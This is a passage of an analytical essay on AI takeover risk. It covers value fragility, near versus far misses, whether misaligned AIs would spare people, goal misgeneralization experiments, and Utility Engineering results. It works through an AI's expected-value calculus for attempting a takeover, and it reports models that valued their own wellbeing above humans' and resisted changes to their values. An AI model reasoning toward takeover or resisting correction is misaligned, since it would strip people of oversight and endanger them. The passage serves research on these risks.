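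Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that optimizing an incomplete proxy drives every omitted attribute to its floor. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth points out that the proof requires only that the proxy increase with the attributes it includes, whether or not people value them. The theorem therefore covers far misses as well as near ones. An AI whose proxy counts only squiggles omits all four goods, and if they all compete with squiggles for resources, they all end up at zero.

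Neth is less satisfied with their second theorem, which gives a condition under which the loss must be unlimited. The condition excludes any utility function with a lowest possible value, yet optimizing a proxy can obviously do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. And the theorem shows only that the harm would be great if the floors were low enough, which they may not be. Neth proposes a different condition, called Actual Balance, which holds if some good that the proxy omits is above its floor today and every feasible world with that good at its floor would be worse than the present one. When it holds, optimizing the proxy eventually leaves the world worse than it was at the start.

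Suppose the present world controls only one of the 100 units and divides it evenly among the four goods, which gives it the scores in the last row of the table. If every good is essential, a world without novelty scores zero, so an AI that left out novelty would make things worse than they are now. If goods can replace each other, the same AI would raise the score from 10% to 87%. Neth distinguishes the loss compared with the best possible outcome from the loss compared with the status quo. When goods can replace each other, the AI's outcome is 13 points below the best possible one but 77 points above the status quo. An AI that made only squiggles would make the world worse than it is now under either way of scoring.

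The status quo isn't the only fair comparison, since people without the AI might eventually have used the other 99 units well. The percentages also require more than agreement on how to rank the worlds. If everyone squared their scores, the ranking would stay the same, but 87% would become 75%. Neth's Actual Balance avoids this problem because it depends only on the ranking. The zeros in the table also stay at zero, but only because the model treats squiggles as neutral and assumes that no world is worse than an empty universe. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* criticizes a similar model, in which the value of the future is a product of factors that are all above zero, and argues that people could easily produce futures of negative value. A world in which an AI used suffering minds as factory workers would rank below every world in the table.

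### What fragility explains about a takeover

An AI's goals affect both whether it tries to take over the world and what it does if it succeeds. In informal notes from August 2024, Carlsmith asked separately how fragility affects the future after a takeover, an AI's motive to attempt a takeover that would be extremely easy, and its motive to attempt one that might fail.

Fragility matters most obviously to the value of the future after a takeover. A far miss makes it redundant there, because the weak value premise is already that the future will be worth little. A far miss also reduces how hard the AI has to optimize before its behaviour differs from what we would want. In the notes, Carlsmith observes that agents with slightly different values can behave similarly when they pursue those values mildly, so a near miss needs a good deal of optimization to make a difference. But even a fairly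 relaxed pursuit of paperclips produces very little that people want. The AI still has to be ambitious enough to displace people, since a relaxed paperclip maker might leave most of the world alone. However, nobody needs to explain why its goal would diverge from ours at the extremes, because the two were never close.

A far miss also makes it less important how many AIs end up in charge. Suppose four AIs share the 100 units equally, and each leaves out a different one of the four goods. Each AI divides its share evenly among the three goods it values, so every good receives 25 units in total, which is the best possible division. The result could be wonderful if the goods can occur in separate lives. If they have to occur together in the same lives, each AI's region may be as worthless as a universe run by that AI alone. If all four AIs miss widely, dividing the universe between them would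 help nobody, since one might make squiggles and another giant clocks. Carlsmith notes that many people expect a balance of power to reduce the danger from fragility, but he hasn't seen a very strong explanation of why it would. The example gives one possible explanation, but it works only for near misses with different omissions.

Fragility contributes much less to the prediction that an AI will take over when doing so is easy. An AI might expect to get 99% of what it wants from a future run by humans. If it could take over with almost no risk, and by a method that didn't conflict with its other motives, the remaining 1% would be reason enough to do so. Carlsmith thinks this argument applies about as well to an AI with perfect long-term values, because it would see that imperfect and quarrelsome humans were unlikely to produce the best future on their own. Fragility and a far miss therefore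 explain why people should fear such a takeover, but they aren't needed to explain why it would happen.

A takeover that might fail is different, because the AI has to compare what it could win with what it already has. Let a successful takeover be worth 1 to the AI and a failed attempt 0, and let h be the value to the AI of leaving humans in charge. If nothing else counts against the attempt, it is worth making when its chance of success, p, satisfies

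p > h.

Now fragility matters in reverse, because h measures how much the AI would like a human future. If small differences in values don't matter much, h might be 0.99 for an AI whose goals are a near miss, and it would leave people alone unless it was more than 99% sure of success. If small differences are ruinous in both directions, h might be 0.01, and even an AI with nearly human values could become an adversary, because a 2% chance of success would be tempting.

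A squiggle maximizer would have a low h even if fragility were false, because people don't make squiggles. It would also need less foresight, since it only has to notice that ordinary human life contains very few squiggles. A near-miss AI would have to predict that people will one day optimize the future intensely, and that their idea of perfection will differ disastrously from its own. Carlsmith finds it strange to imagine AIs reasoning in such philosophical terms, though he expects sufficiently intelligent ones to recognize fragility if it is true.

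Yet a far miss doesn't guarantee a low h. Carlsmith considers an AI that gets 99% of its possible utility from a very small amount of resources and needs the galaxies only for the last 1%. If people were willing to give it that small amount, its h would be 0.99, however strange its goal was. Success may also be worth less when AIs have to share it. If ten AIs with different goals had to cooperate and split the winnings, success might be worth only 0.1 to each. An AI with an h of 0.01 would then want at least a 10% chance of success, and one with an h of 0.2 wouldn't join even if success were certain. So the prediction that an AI will gamble on a takeover depends on how greedy it is as well as on how far its goals are from ours.

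### Whether a far miss relies on fragility anyway

The newer argument may still depend on fragility. Yudkowsky describes a far miss as terms that were roughly right in training going wrong at their maximum. This sounds like extremal Goodhart, the usual explanation for fragility, and Carlsmith cites the remark as evidence that the two arguments are continuous. If the far miss comes from that mechanism, doubts about fragility may count against it too.

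A small example shows how far the objection goes. Suppose that x measures how much an assistant reassures its users, and that the true benefit is

U(x) = x − x²/400.

Reassurance helps up to a point and then does harm. During training, x never goes above 10, and the assistant learns the simpler rule

Ũ(x) = x.

The rule is never wrong by more than 0.25 in training. If the assistant later becomes able to provide 50 units of reassurance, it will provide all 50, which is the best choice. If it becomes able to provide 400, it will provide all 400, where the true benefit is zero. The best choice would have been 200, with a benefit of 100.

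This assistant's goal could count as a near miss or a far one, because the two functions are nearly identical over the range that appeared in training but very different over everything the assistant might eventually do. Yudkowsky's version of the far miss uses the wider range, so it relies on a claim about how learned goals behave outside the training data. Grace's comparison with learned faces is an objection to that claim. Someone who thinks that networks extend human concepts well enough to new cases, or that people will correct them in time, has the same reasons to doubt this kind of far miss as to doubt fragility. Calling the goal a far miss doesn't answer those doubts, because they are about whether the goal ends up far away.

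But the objection doesn't show that the far miss relies on value fragility itself. In the example with four goods, fragility concerns which column of the table is right, while the breakdown of learned terms concerns which row the AI ends up in. The machine without boredom has learned every other value perfectly and none of its terms has broken down, so its future is worthless only if novelty is essential. An AI whose terms have all broken down may produce nothing that counts as any of the goods, in which case it scores zero in both columns. Someone could think that leaving out novelty would remove 13% of the future's value and still expect learned goals to break down when a superintelligence pursues them, and someone else could think that every good is essential but that networks will learn them all properly.

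The other route to a far miss doesn't require a nearly correct measure of human welfare to go wrong at its maximum. In Bensinger's picture of a mind full of competing drives, new circumstances can upset the balance among them even if the AI isn't pushing anything to an extreme. People who first encountered contraception had a new option, and they weren't searching through every possible future for the best one. This route still assumes that a match between drives and good behaviour will fail under new conditions, so worries about generalization apply to it too.

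The newer argument therefore replaces a claim about human values with one about machine learning. Researchers can at least study the newer claim by training systems in one setting and testing them in another, whereas they can't settle by experiment whether a perfect day would lose its worth through repetition.

### Fragility as a fallback

Even if the case for catastrophe doesn't need fragility when goals miss widely, its defenders can still use fragility to answer critics who expect a near miss. A critic may say that language models learn human concepts from human writing, so their goals will probably be close to ours. A defender can dispute this, or can accept it and reply that goals close to ours still aren't good enough, because value is fragile.

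How much fragility matters as a fallback depends on how likely a near miss is. Suppose that a far miss by an AI powerful enough to take over has a 95% chance of leading to a worthless future. For a near miss, someone who rejects fragility might put the chance at 10%, and someone who accepts it might say 90%. If nine out of ten such AIs would be far misses and the rest near misses, their overall estimates are 86.5% and 94.5%, so their disagreement about fragility makes little difference. If only two out of ten would be far misses, the estimates are 27% and 91%. Evidence that trained goals are close to ours therefore makes fragility more important to the argument.

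People can also rely on fragility as a fallback without noticing. Carlsmith thinks the discussion in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* assumes throughout that an AI's motives have to be exactly right. Evidence that training was imperfect doesn't show how large the error in those motives is. To get from an error of unknown size to a worthless future, one needs either a reason to think the error is large or the claim that even a small error would be fatal. Anyone who argues for that conclusion from evidence of imperfection alone is relying on fragility, even if they say they expect a far miss.

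The fallback is also weakest against the critics who most need answering. In the best examples of fragility, an entire value is missing, but an AI that came close by learning from human writing would more probably get some weights or boundaries slightly wrong. In the example with four goods, an AI that gave one of them twice as much as each of the others achieved at least 95% of the best result, even when every good was essential.

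Small errors would be more serious if there were many of them and their effects multiplied. *No Easy Eutopia*, which MacAskill wrote with Moorhouse for *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), a series of essays about how good the future could be, treats the value of the future as a product of many factors. Futures that achieve most of the possible value are then rare, even among those that do well on the average factor. A future that achieves 90% of the best possible result on each of four factors has 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of the possible value. With a hundred factors, it has about 0.003%. The geometric mean in the earlier example would give 90% in both cases, because it takes a root that cancels out the number of factors. If human value has many parts that multiply in this way, a supporter of fragility doesn't need to find a value that an AI has left out completely.

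Forethought, which published the essays, calls a moral view "easygoing" if it ranks a wide range of futures as close to the best, and "fussy" if it ranks few that way. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that most plausible views are fussy, and that a society that reached a near-best future would probably have had to aim for it deliberately. This supports part of the fallback argument. But a future can fall far short of the best one and still be very good. A future with a tenth of the achievable value might contain trillions of happy lives, and few people would consider it comparable to a universe of squiggles.

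Their conclusion also applies to people. If a hundred factors multiply, humans running the future will probably get many of them slightly wrong too, since they disagree about what matters and have often been badly mistaken about it. They might then lose almost all of the achievable value, as the near-miss AI would. So an argument that handing the future to such an AI would be a catastrophe compared with keeping it has to show that the AI's errors would be worse than ours. Carlsmith isn't sure that they would be. He thinks the personas of current AIs may not be very far from the range of human values, and that developers could perhaps make them closer than many humans are to certain ideals of virtue and reflection.

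## Whether partial overlap with human values would be enough

An AI whose goals mostly differ from human values might still care about people a little. If training produces a messy mix of drives, one of them could be a weak desire for people to get what they want, and an AI that controlled the universe could satisfy it with a tiny share of its resources. If the AI could reach four billion galaxies with a hundred billion stars each, a trillionth of its resources would be 400 million stars. A good future on that scale would be far from worthless, which is a problem for the weak value premise.

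### The price of sparing people

Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, considers an AI completely indifferent to people. It could burn the living things on Earth for energy. Even if it didn't, Earth would freeze once the AI enclosed the Sun to collect its light. The AI would also have a reason to get rid of people, since they might build a rival superintelligence. Soares compares people to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car and which survive today because some people like having them.

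In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky notes that Earth catches only about 4.5 ten-billionths of the light that leaves the Sun, so an AI would give up very little by leaving Earth its sunlight. He compares asking an AI for that much to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which Arnault would refuse. Even if the sacrifice is tiny, the AI still has to be willing to make it.

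In a comment on Soares's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano drew a different lesson from similar numbers. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth, and that keeping Earth livable would delay its expansion by about a month. With so little at stake, even a tiny preference for or against people would decide what the AI did. Similarly, a billionaire who ignores a stranger's letter may still give much more than $77 to a cause he cares about slightly. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano thinks most societies would spend far more than that on many goals, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods that people are fairly sure don't exist.

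How large a gift a small preference produces depends on how the AI combines its preferences. Suppose it divides its resources between squiggles and people, in shares x and y that add up to 1, and gives people a weight w of one millionth. If it maximizes

(1 − w) log x + w log y,

it gives people exactly a millionth of everything, which would be 4,000 of the four billion galaxies. With square roots in place of the logarithms, it gives them about w², or a trillionth. If it simply adds up the weighted amounts, it gives them nothing, just as the town planner with a slight preference for homes left no room for parks.

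Even the AI that adds things up might spare the people who already exist. There are only about eight billion of them, so keeping them alive would take few resources. The AI would do it if it valued their survival more than the few squiggles it could have made with those resources.

### Why an AI might be slightly kind

Christiano gave his reasons for expecting such a preference in the comments on another of Soares's posts, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023). A later post, *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?*, reprints much of their exchange. Christiano uses "kindness" to mean caring that whatever weak creatures happen to exist get what they want. He measures it by the share of resources an agent would spend on this.

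People kill cows when it serves their other goals, but they also care a little about what happens to the cows. Christiano thinks humanity would give well over a millionth of its resources to protecting the preferences of weak creatures. He took Yudkowsky and Soares to be about 90% sure that an AI would give less than a trillionth. Such an AI would be a million times less kind than the one intelligent species anyone has observed, and he saw no good reason for their confidence.

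Christiano also argued that the messier a mind's preferences are, the more chances there are for some kindness to be among them. Yudkowsky and Soares reason similarly when they say that an AI with a huge mix of drives probably has at least one that is open-ended. Kind drives may be rarer than open-ended ones, but anyone persuaded by the book's argument should give Christiano's some weight too. Training wouldn't necessarily remove such a small amount of kindness, because the kindness would hardly affect the AI's score.

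One objection is that people who generalize from human kindness to AI chose to consider kindness only because humans happen to have it. Christiano accepts that this would be a mistake for a human peculiarity such as a love of art. But he argues that any species that builds a powerful AI has reason to ask whether the AI will be kind, even if the species isn't kind itself.

Yudkowsky listed many accidents of human history that might explain our kindness, including the need to trade favours and the use of empathy to understand others. Christiano replied that a long list makes kindness look less unusual. If ten unrelated factors each add a little, their effects will tend to average out, and a species is less likely to end up with no kindness at all. AIs have other possible sources of kindness, since developers train them to imitate people and behave kindly.

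Christiano finds one argument for unkind AIs compelling. The argument is that evolution shaped human motives while our ancestors were still fairly dumb, and with more time it might have removed their kindness as they became smarter. Developers, by contrast, keep training an AI as it gets smarter. But he thinks continued training would remove kindness only if kindness were a disadvantage in training.

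He put the chance that AIs would be slightly kind at around 50%, or somewhat lower, and thought a figure near zero was absurd. He still thought a takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. AIs at war with one another might need to seize resources quickly, because a few days' lead could decide who won. A fairly weak AI might kill people to make its threats credible or prevent interference. An AI might also want the Earth itself, perhaps as a giant data centre.

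Another commenter on Soares's post estimated that a misaligned AI that took over would have a 50% chance of killing more than 99% of people and, if it did, a two-thirds chance of killing everyone. This implies about a one-in-three chance of extinction after a takeover. The commenter later lowered the 50% figure to perhaps 20%. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* similarly expects large fractions of humanity to die but considers extinction unlikely.

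### Caring in the right way

Soares granted that if an AI spent even a trillionth of its resources on satisfying people's preferences in precisely the right way, people alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he doubted that the AI would find the right way. For example, he asked whether an AI that wanted to satisfy a baby's preferences would let the baby grow up.

He also doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might pay $5 for all the world's fish to have their preferences satisfied, but not if the same $5 could help them develop into creatures that understood friendship. If most people are like this, human kindness isn't an example of what Christiano hopes to find in an AI.

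Yudkowsky and Soares expand on this answer on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, where they say they don't expect an AI to acquire a preference for every concept in its training data. Humans do seem willing to care about almost anything, and at least one reader of the book's parable about prime numbers of stones will probably bring 41 stones home to prove a point. But Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that this is a human quirk rooted in peer pressure and tribal life. They then imagine, for the sake of argument, an AI that does spend a millionth or a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want".

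Their main point is that having some human values is different from having all of them at a low weight. Let H stand for human values, H̃ for an imperfect copy, and A for everything else the AI wants. An AI with complete human values at low weight would maximize

(1 − w)A + wH.

If an AI that gave some weight to human values H ran out of useful things to do for its other goal, A, it would use its remaining resources to give people a good future. An AI that had picked up only some human values would have H̃ in place of H and would use those resources for whatever H̃ ranked highest. Giving H̃ more weight would make the AI devote more resources to people, but they still might not like the result.

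The formula also treats the AI's preferences as independent, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to distort one another. People who want to preserve nature might still get rid of parasites that cause agonizing deaths if they could. Similarly, an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might change people to suit its other preferences.

They list many ways in which an AI could satisfy some version of caring about people:

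- It grants everyone's wishes until somebody wishes for humanity to be destroyed.
- It builds a small world that satisfies people's desire for revenge as fully as their desire for love.
- It holds humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.
- It counts all animals as people and builds a paradise for nematodes, which are the most numerous.

Yudkowsky and Soares say these are illustrations, not predictions. They expect the AI either not to care at all or to care in some much stranger way.

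This is a value fragility argument, applied to a small part of the AI's goals. The AI has already set aside a budget for people, so it doesn't matter how alien the rest of it is. A slight error in its idea of what to do with that budget supposedly ruins the future for them. When Carlsmith accepts value fragility for the sake of argument, he makes a possible exception for goals that give real weight to something exactly right. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that the small part of an AI's goals concerned with people would qualify.

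### Whether slight kindness would go wrong

Kindness has an advantage over the wishes in Yudkowsky's older stories because its beneficiaries can object. The Outcome Pump worked regardless of whether its owner liked the result. Christiano argued that people who were trying to help a weaker species, and found that it hated their plan, would try something else. He imagined creatures that could communicate clearly and whose preferences were about as coherent as ours. Ordinary respect for the creatures' autonomy would be enough to keep their helpers from doing something the creatures considered as bad as murder, without the helpers having to work out what the creatures would want after ideal reflection.

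Conitzer (2025), in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, argues that it would be hard to give a superintelligence sensible instructions, even if it were willing to follow them. His title suggests a comparison that supports Soares, since even someone devoted to ants might struggle to know what serving them means. The comparison is imperfect, though, because people, unlike ants, can complain in words.

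Soares replied that people might approve of every change and still reach an outcome they would have rejected at the start. Many teenagers hold foolish philosophies, and some might commit to them permanently if they had the power. This is a real danger, but a much slower one than an AI that kills everybody on the first day. A reader of the exchange suggested that anyone worried about ruining aliens by helping them could leave them alone.

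Yudkowsky and Soares describe a scenario in which an AI leaves people alone and things end badly. The AI moves digital copies of people's minds into a simulated world and stops interfering, and the first people to master that world become permanent dictators. But humanity could end up under a permanent dictator without any AI takeover, so this isn't a good reason to think the AI's kindness is defective. The scenario shows that being left alone is risky, but being left alone may still be far better than extinction.

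An AI's error about *whom* to help would be harder to correct, because the AI wouldn't be trying to please the actual people who complained. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, expects the concept of kindness to become incoherent as a mind grows more powerful and reflects on it. An AI might decide that the people who exist now aren't special, and direct its kindness toward minds it finds more appealing. Habryka speculates that a language model's ideal human might be something far better than we are at producing internet text.

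A reader of *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* answered that an AI with any kindness would foresee where its reflection would lead and avoid a result it found horrifying. Habryka replied that the process needn't feel horrifying to the AI going through it. Some people have reasoned their way to the view that only pleasure matters. He finds their reasoning deeply horrifying, but they presumably didn't.

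Christiano thought this amounted to predicting that humans too would stop caring about existing creatures after enough reflection. He doubted that people would give up 99% of their kindness this way. If he is right, an AI with a similar kind of concern could also keep it, though nobody knows how similar an AI's concern would be.

The case for small preferences also applies to unpleasant ones. Another reader asked why an AI with one part in a trillion of kindness wouldn't also have tiny preferences for seeing its enemies suffer or for wielding arbitrary power. The reader thought it might be better to die than to live under an AI with that mix of desires. Christiano agreed that an AI might well care about people in ways that conflict with what they want. He was arguing only against the claim that it would be indifferent enough to kill them for their atoms.

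The exchange made Soares slightly more inclined to think that a random misaligned AI would keep existing people around and warp them in some direction it preferred. He gave this kind of outcome a chance of at least one in a thousand. Some of the remaining disagreement is about definitions, because Soares counts it as death if an AI replaces humanity with an improved imitation.

The fragility argument is weaker for human survival than it is for the future as a whole. An AI that cares faintly about people might just avoid killing them and leave them some sunlight, rather than search every possible arrangement of matter for the one that best satisfies its idea of kindness. Doing that requires much less knowledge of human values than designing a civilization for them. So "everyone dies" doesn't follow from a far miss alone. It also requires the claim that AIs will have no usable kindness at all,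 which the book site's list of ways to care badly doesn't establish.

### Descendants who differ from us

If slight differences in values were enough to ruin the future, people would also have reason to fear one another. Hanson makes the same kind of argument about human descendants. In his review of the 2025 book, he takes all future creatures changed by selection or training and divides them into a small group, "us", and a much bigger group, "them". He argues that if unpredictable change made "them" deadly to "us", we would have to prevent any large and changed group of descendants from existing. He adds that if selection rarely produces joy, neither group will be happy, so it is hard to see why anyone should care which one wins.

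Some people told Hanson that AI is different because it might change faster than other descendants. He replied that human culture also changes values quickly, and that he isn't sure why clock time should matter more than how much the creatures themselves experience. He suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares underrate cultural changes in values because they see culture as minor compared with DNA.

A commenter on the review compared values to the design of an engine. Most random changes to the blueprint will ruin the engine, but a competent engineer can change it safely. Similarly, creatures who love fun can preserve it by deliberately making other creatures who love fun. This answers Hanson only for descendants whose values somebody steers, and the commenter seems to accept his conclusion for those whose values drift. Yet human values have drifted for thousands of years without anyone steering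 them, and most people don't think the result is worthless. Our ancestors might have disagreed, though, and we judge the result by the values that the drift gave us.

Carlsmith argues that the problem already arises among people alive today, not just with distant descendants. Some of his friends would accept both endless repetition of the best experience and lives spent inside machines that simulate experiences. By Yudkowsky's standards, their values would destroy everything worthwhile. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, share a lot with negative utilitarians, who want only to minimize suffering. But if each group could optimize the universe, the classical utilitarians would fill it with bliss and the negative utilitarians might leave it empty. Even two classical utilitarians might favour slightly different kinds of optimal pleasure, and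 each might regard the other's universe as a waste.

To show how such differences could stay hidden, Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison of moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. It doesn't matter which line a passenger takes from Balboa Park to West Oakland, but after that the red line goes to Richmond and the green line goes the opposite way, to Warm Springs. Most moral systems likewise agree that stealing from the poor is wrong, but they disagree about extreme cases that nobody has had to face.

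Carlsmith also points out that people resemble the AIs that Soares expects, since people also have to reconcile a mess of drives. He calls it a strong and convenient assumption, which nobody has defended, that human values would converge with enough reflection. If people's selfish desires could eventually be satisfied, leaving their more generous ones in charge, an AI's strange desires might be satisfied as well. Taken far enough, the fragility argument implies that a person should trust only their present self, since reading a book or falling in love might change their values slightly.

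Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion, and he thinks many humans would produce a future far better than paperclips. He thinks the problem is partly power, because it is frightening to imagine *anyone* as dictator of the universe. One of his readers added that if sharing the world with creatures whose values differ from ours were bad in itself, population growth would be bad for us. Yet few people would prefer a world of 800 million people to one of 8 billion just because each person would have a larger share of the power. Carlsmith replies to this sort of optimism that good values still need some power behind them, since a world divided among rival makers of staples and thumbtacks might have no room for people.

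Someone who expects AIs to miss widely can fear them without condemning other people. In terms of the target model, where r is the greatest distance from human values at which a goal still leads to a good future, this person has to believe only that

distance between humans < r < distance from humans to AIs.

In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Soares describes a fairly large r. He would count it as a win if the future belonged to strange artificial or alien minds having their own kinds of fun, even if he could barely understand them. He doesn't ask that AIs share his preference for vanilla ice cream over chocolate. He fears a universe of endlessly varied and complex puppet shows with no audience, because the AI that made them never had feelings.

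Christiano thought the puppet shows frightened people mainly because they sounded silly and the AI had killed everyone to make them. He argued that if the AI's desires came from a selection process much like the one that produced ours, we should consider how we would want to be treated in its place. Soares answered that he had written the parable with this case in mind. The two disagree about whether the processes that produce AIs are likely to produce minds with something worth caring about. Hanson's view that joy is common would suggest that they are.

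Sufficiently distant descendants are also a problem for the far-miss reply. Suppose each generation's values differ from the previous generation's by one unit, and that r is 50. If every change goes in the same direction, descendants will reach the limit in 50 generations. If the changes are independent and go in random directions, the typical distance grows with the square root of the number of generations, so reaching the limit will take about 2,500 generations. At 25 years a generation, that is between 1,250 and 62,500 years. Hanson could therefore accept that AIs will start out much further from us than our children will and still say that the argument eventually applies to our descendants too.

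It does imply a bad outcome for them if nobody guides the change. But slow change gives people time to notice what they are losing, whereas an AI that starts out beyond r and takes over at once gives them none. This is a good reason to worry more about the AI, but it depends on a sudden takeover, and Hanson doubts that people will lose their influence so early.

Looking at distant futures may not settle which ones to prefer. *On seeing the difference between profound and meaningless radically alien futures* imagines a humanity that has grown for a million years into something the size of a galaxy. Videos of its world might look as meaningless to us as videos of a world that AIs had taken over. The essay first answers that the human future would seem more ethically meaningful to us in many fairly immediate ways. If that is wrong, someone who prefers the human future would have to care about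 how it came about as well as what it contains.

### Values that are not fragile

If an AI filled the universe with squiggles, some people might not lose what they care about most. Knutsson and Vinding describe a family of suffering-focused views. The most extreme is concerned only with minimizing suffering, while others also count harms such as injustice or give some weight to positive well-being. *Minimalist Axiologies* (Center for Reducing Suffering, 2024) explores views on which nothing has positive value in itself. Good things are instead good because of how they relate to other things, for example by preventing suffering. Many of these views have Buddhist or Epicurean roots.

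If the value of a world is −S, where S is the total suffering in it, the best possible score is zero. An empty universe would score zero, and so would one in which a mind without boredom replayed one perfect day forever. Almost any goal would be good enough as long as pursuing it didn't cause suffering, though a violent takeover could cause a great deal.

Views that count both happiness and suffering fall in between. Suppose the value of a world is P − kS, where P is the amount of good in it, S is the amount of suffering, and k is the weight given to a unit of suffering relative to a unit of good. A world of squiggles scores zero for any k. A human future with 100 units of good and 2 of suffering scores 80 if k is 10, so losing it to squiggles would be a disaster. If k is 100, the same future scores −100, and squiggles would be an improvement. People can therefore agree on exactly what an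 AI will do and still disagree about whether it would be a catastrophe.

Value is also less fragile for people with modest ambitions. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, a commenter said that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls the distant universe. Such people would get nearly everything they want from a safe and pleasant Earth, even if an AI used every other star for squiggles. Soares thinks many who say this would change their minds on reflection. He and Yudkowsky write on the book's website that it would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale to confine humanity to a terrarium when it could have filled the stars with life. So partial overlap might be enough for people who mainly want to survive, even if it falls far short of what Soares hopes for.

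For people whose main concern is suffering, some overlap could be worse than none. An AI that ignored people might kill them quickly, whereas one that half-understood them might keep them alive in the small world where everyone can take revenge. If that world held one unit of good and one of suffering, and suffering counted ten times as much as good (k = 10), it would score −9, which is worse than squiggles. Christiano doubted that misaligned AI accounts for most of the risk of suffering on a vast scale. But anyone who gives suffering this much weight can't assume that bringing an AI's goals closer to human values always makes the future better.

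## What trained models show about the size of the miss

Whether an AI would keep any useful concern for people depends on what training puts into it, and researchers can study this in trained systems. If networks learn human values from human writing but get some details wrong, their failures should look like distortions of things people want, such as help that turns into flattery. If training instead produces a mix of drives that happen to earn high scores, some failures should make no sense as anything a person would want, and these should appear in conditions unlike those in training.

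Both views predict good behaviour in training, so that behaviour can't show which is right. Failures in unfamiliar conditions are more useful evidence. A model might apply a human concept with slightly wrong weights or boundaries, which would be a near miss. It might start acting like a different human-like character, such as a villain from a story. A villain could be a terrible ruler, but one who wants comfort, admiration and revenge still wants many things people want, so he probably wouldn't fill the universe with squiggles. Or the model might pursue something foreign to humans, which would be the clearest sign of a far miss.

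### The agent that ran past the coin

The agent that ignores a moved coin comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). It was trained on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent saw only the pixels on the screen and earned 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward was exactly what the designers wanted. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, beside a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles on its way to the right-hand end, so it had kept its skills but was pursuing the wrong goal.

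The raw score can make this failure look like partial success, because an agent that ignores coins will still run into some of them by accident. In a repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

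Langosco and colleagues also tested which wrong goal their agent had learned by letting it walk through the wall at the end of the level. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. But the part of the system that estimates how well the agent is doing gave its highest ratings to positions just before the wall, so it had learned a different stand-in for the coin than the part that chooses moves. The difference didn't matter in training. This is a small version of what Bensinger describes, a mind whose parts happen to agree only under training conditions.

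In another of their games, an agent earned points for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys in training. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the pictures, in the corner of the screen, of the keys it already had.

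In content, these goals are far misses. "Move right" has nothing to do with coins, and no human player would want a picture of a key for its own sake. But more varied training often fixed the problem. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. Training in a maze game needed much more variety, because the agent kept heading for the usual corner until the goal had appeared across quite a large region.

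The experiments show that a correct reward can produce a wrong goal. But they are a poor guide to how wrong a language model's goals will be, because these agents had no concept of a coin or a key before training, and running right was easier to learn than going to the coin.

### Preferences learned from human writing

Carlsmith thinks early exposure to human text makes human concepts more likely to shape a model's motives. As evidence, he points out that researchers who look inside networks often find representations that people can interpret, though he admits researchers are more likely to notice and report the ones they understand. He also thinks it's hard to reconcile the idea that AI thinking is extremely alien with how easily fairly basic training produces human-like, well-behaved assistants. Anthropic has proposed a related theory, the persona selection model, to help explain why modern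 training tends to create human-like AIs.

If models get their values from text, models that learned from similar text should have similar values. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found this pattern in a study of 23 language models. They assembled 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, one of which was the model receiving a pet parrot. They showed the models pairs of descriptions, in both orders, and asked which state they would prefer. They then gave each outcome a utility with a mean μ and a variance σ², chosen so that the formula

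P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

matched the model's choices as closely as possible. Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has a mean one unit higher than y and each variance is a half, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

A good match means a single ranking can describe most of the model's choices, and the match improved as models got bigger. In the largest models, less than 1% of sampled triples formed a loop in which the model preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. The rankings also predicted some answers to open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named their top-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

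Different models' rankings became more alike as the models got bigger, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learned from overlapping data. This is some evidence against the idea that each training run picks up drives more or less by accident, since accidents should make models differ. But models could also converge on the same mistakes.

Some of what they converged on was disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If someone asked it directly, it might deny preferring one nationality to another. The exchange rates come from fitting curves of the form

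U(N) = a ln N + b,

where N is the number of lives. On such a curve, going from 10 lives to 100 adds as much utility as going from 1,000 to 10,000. So if the curves for two countries are equally steep, a tenfold exchange rate means that the gap between them is as big as the gap between saving ten people and saving a hundred.

These failures look like human concepts with badly wrong weights. The models valued lives, wellbeing and nationality, as people do, and larger models generally preferred to avoid outcomes in which an AI gained power by force. The failures are therefore near misses in content. Near misses can still be dangerous, because Thorstad's "rapid swamping" requires only one weight to be wrong by enough, and an AI that valued its own wellbeing far above people's might meet that condition. Larger models were also less willing to accept changes to their own values, though Mazeika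 and colleagues note that this doesn't show that current models actively resist them.

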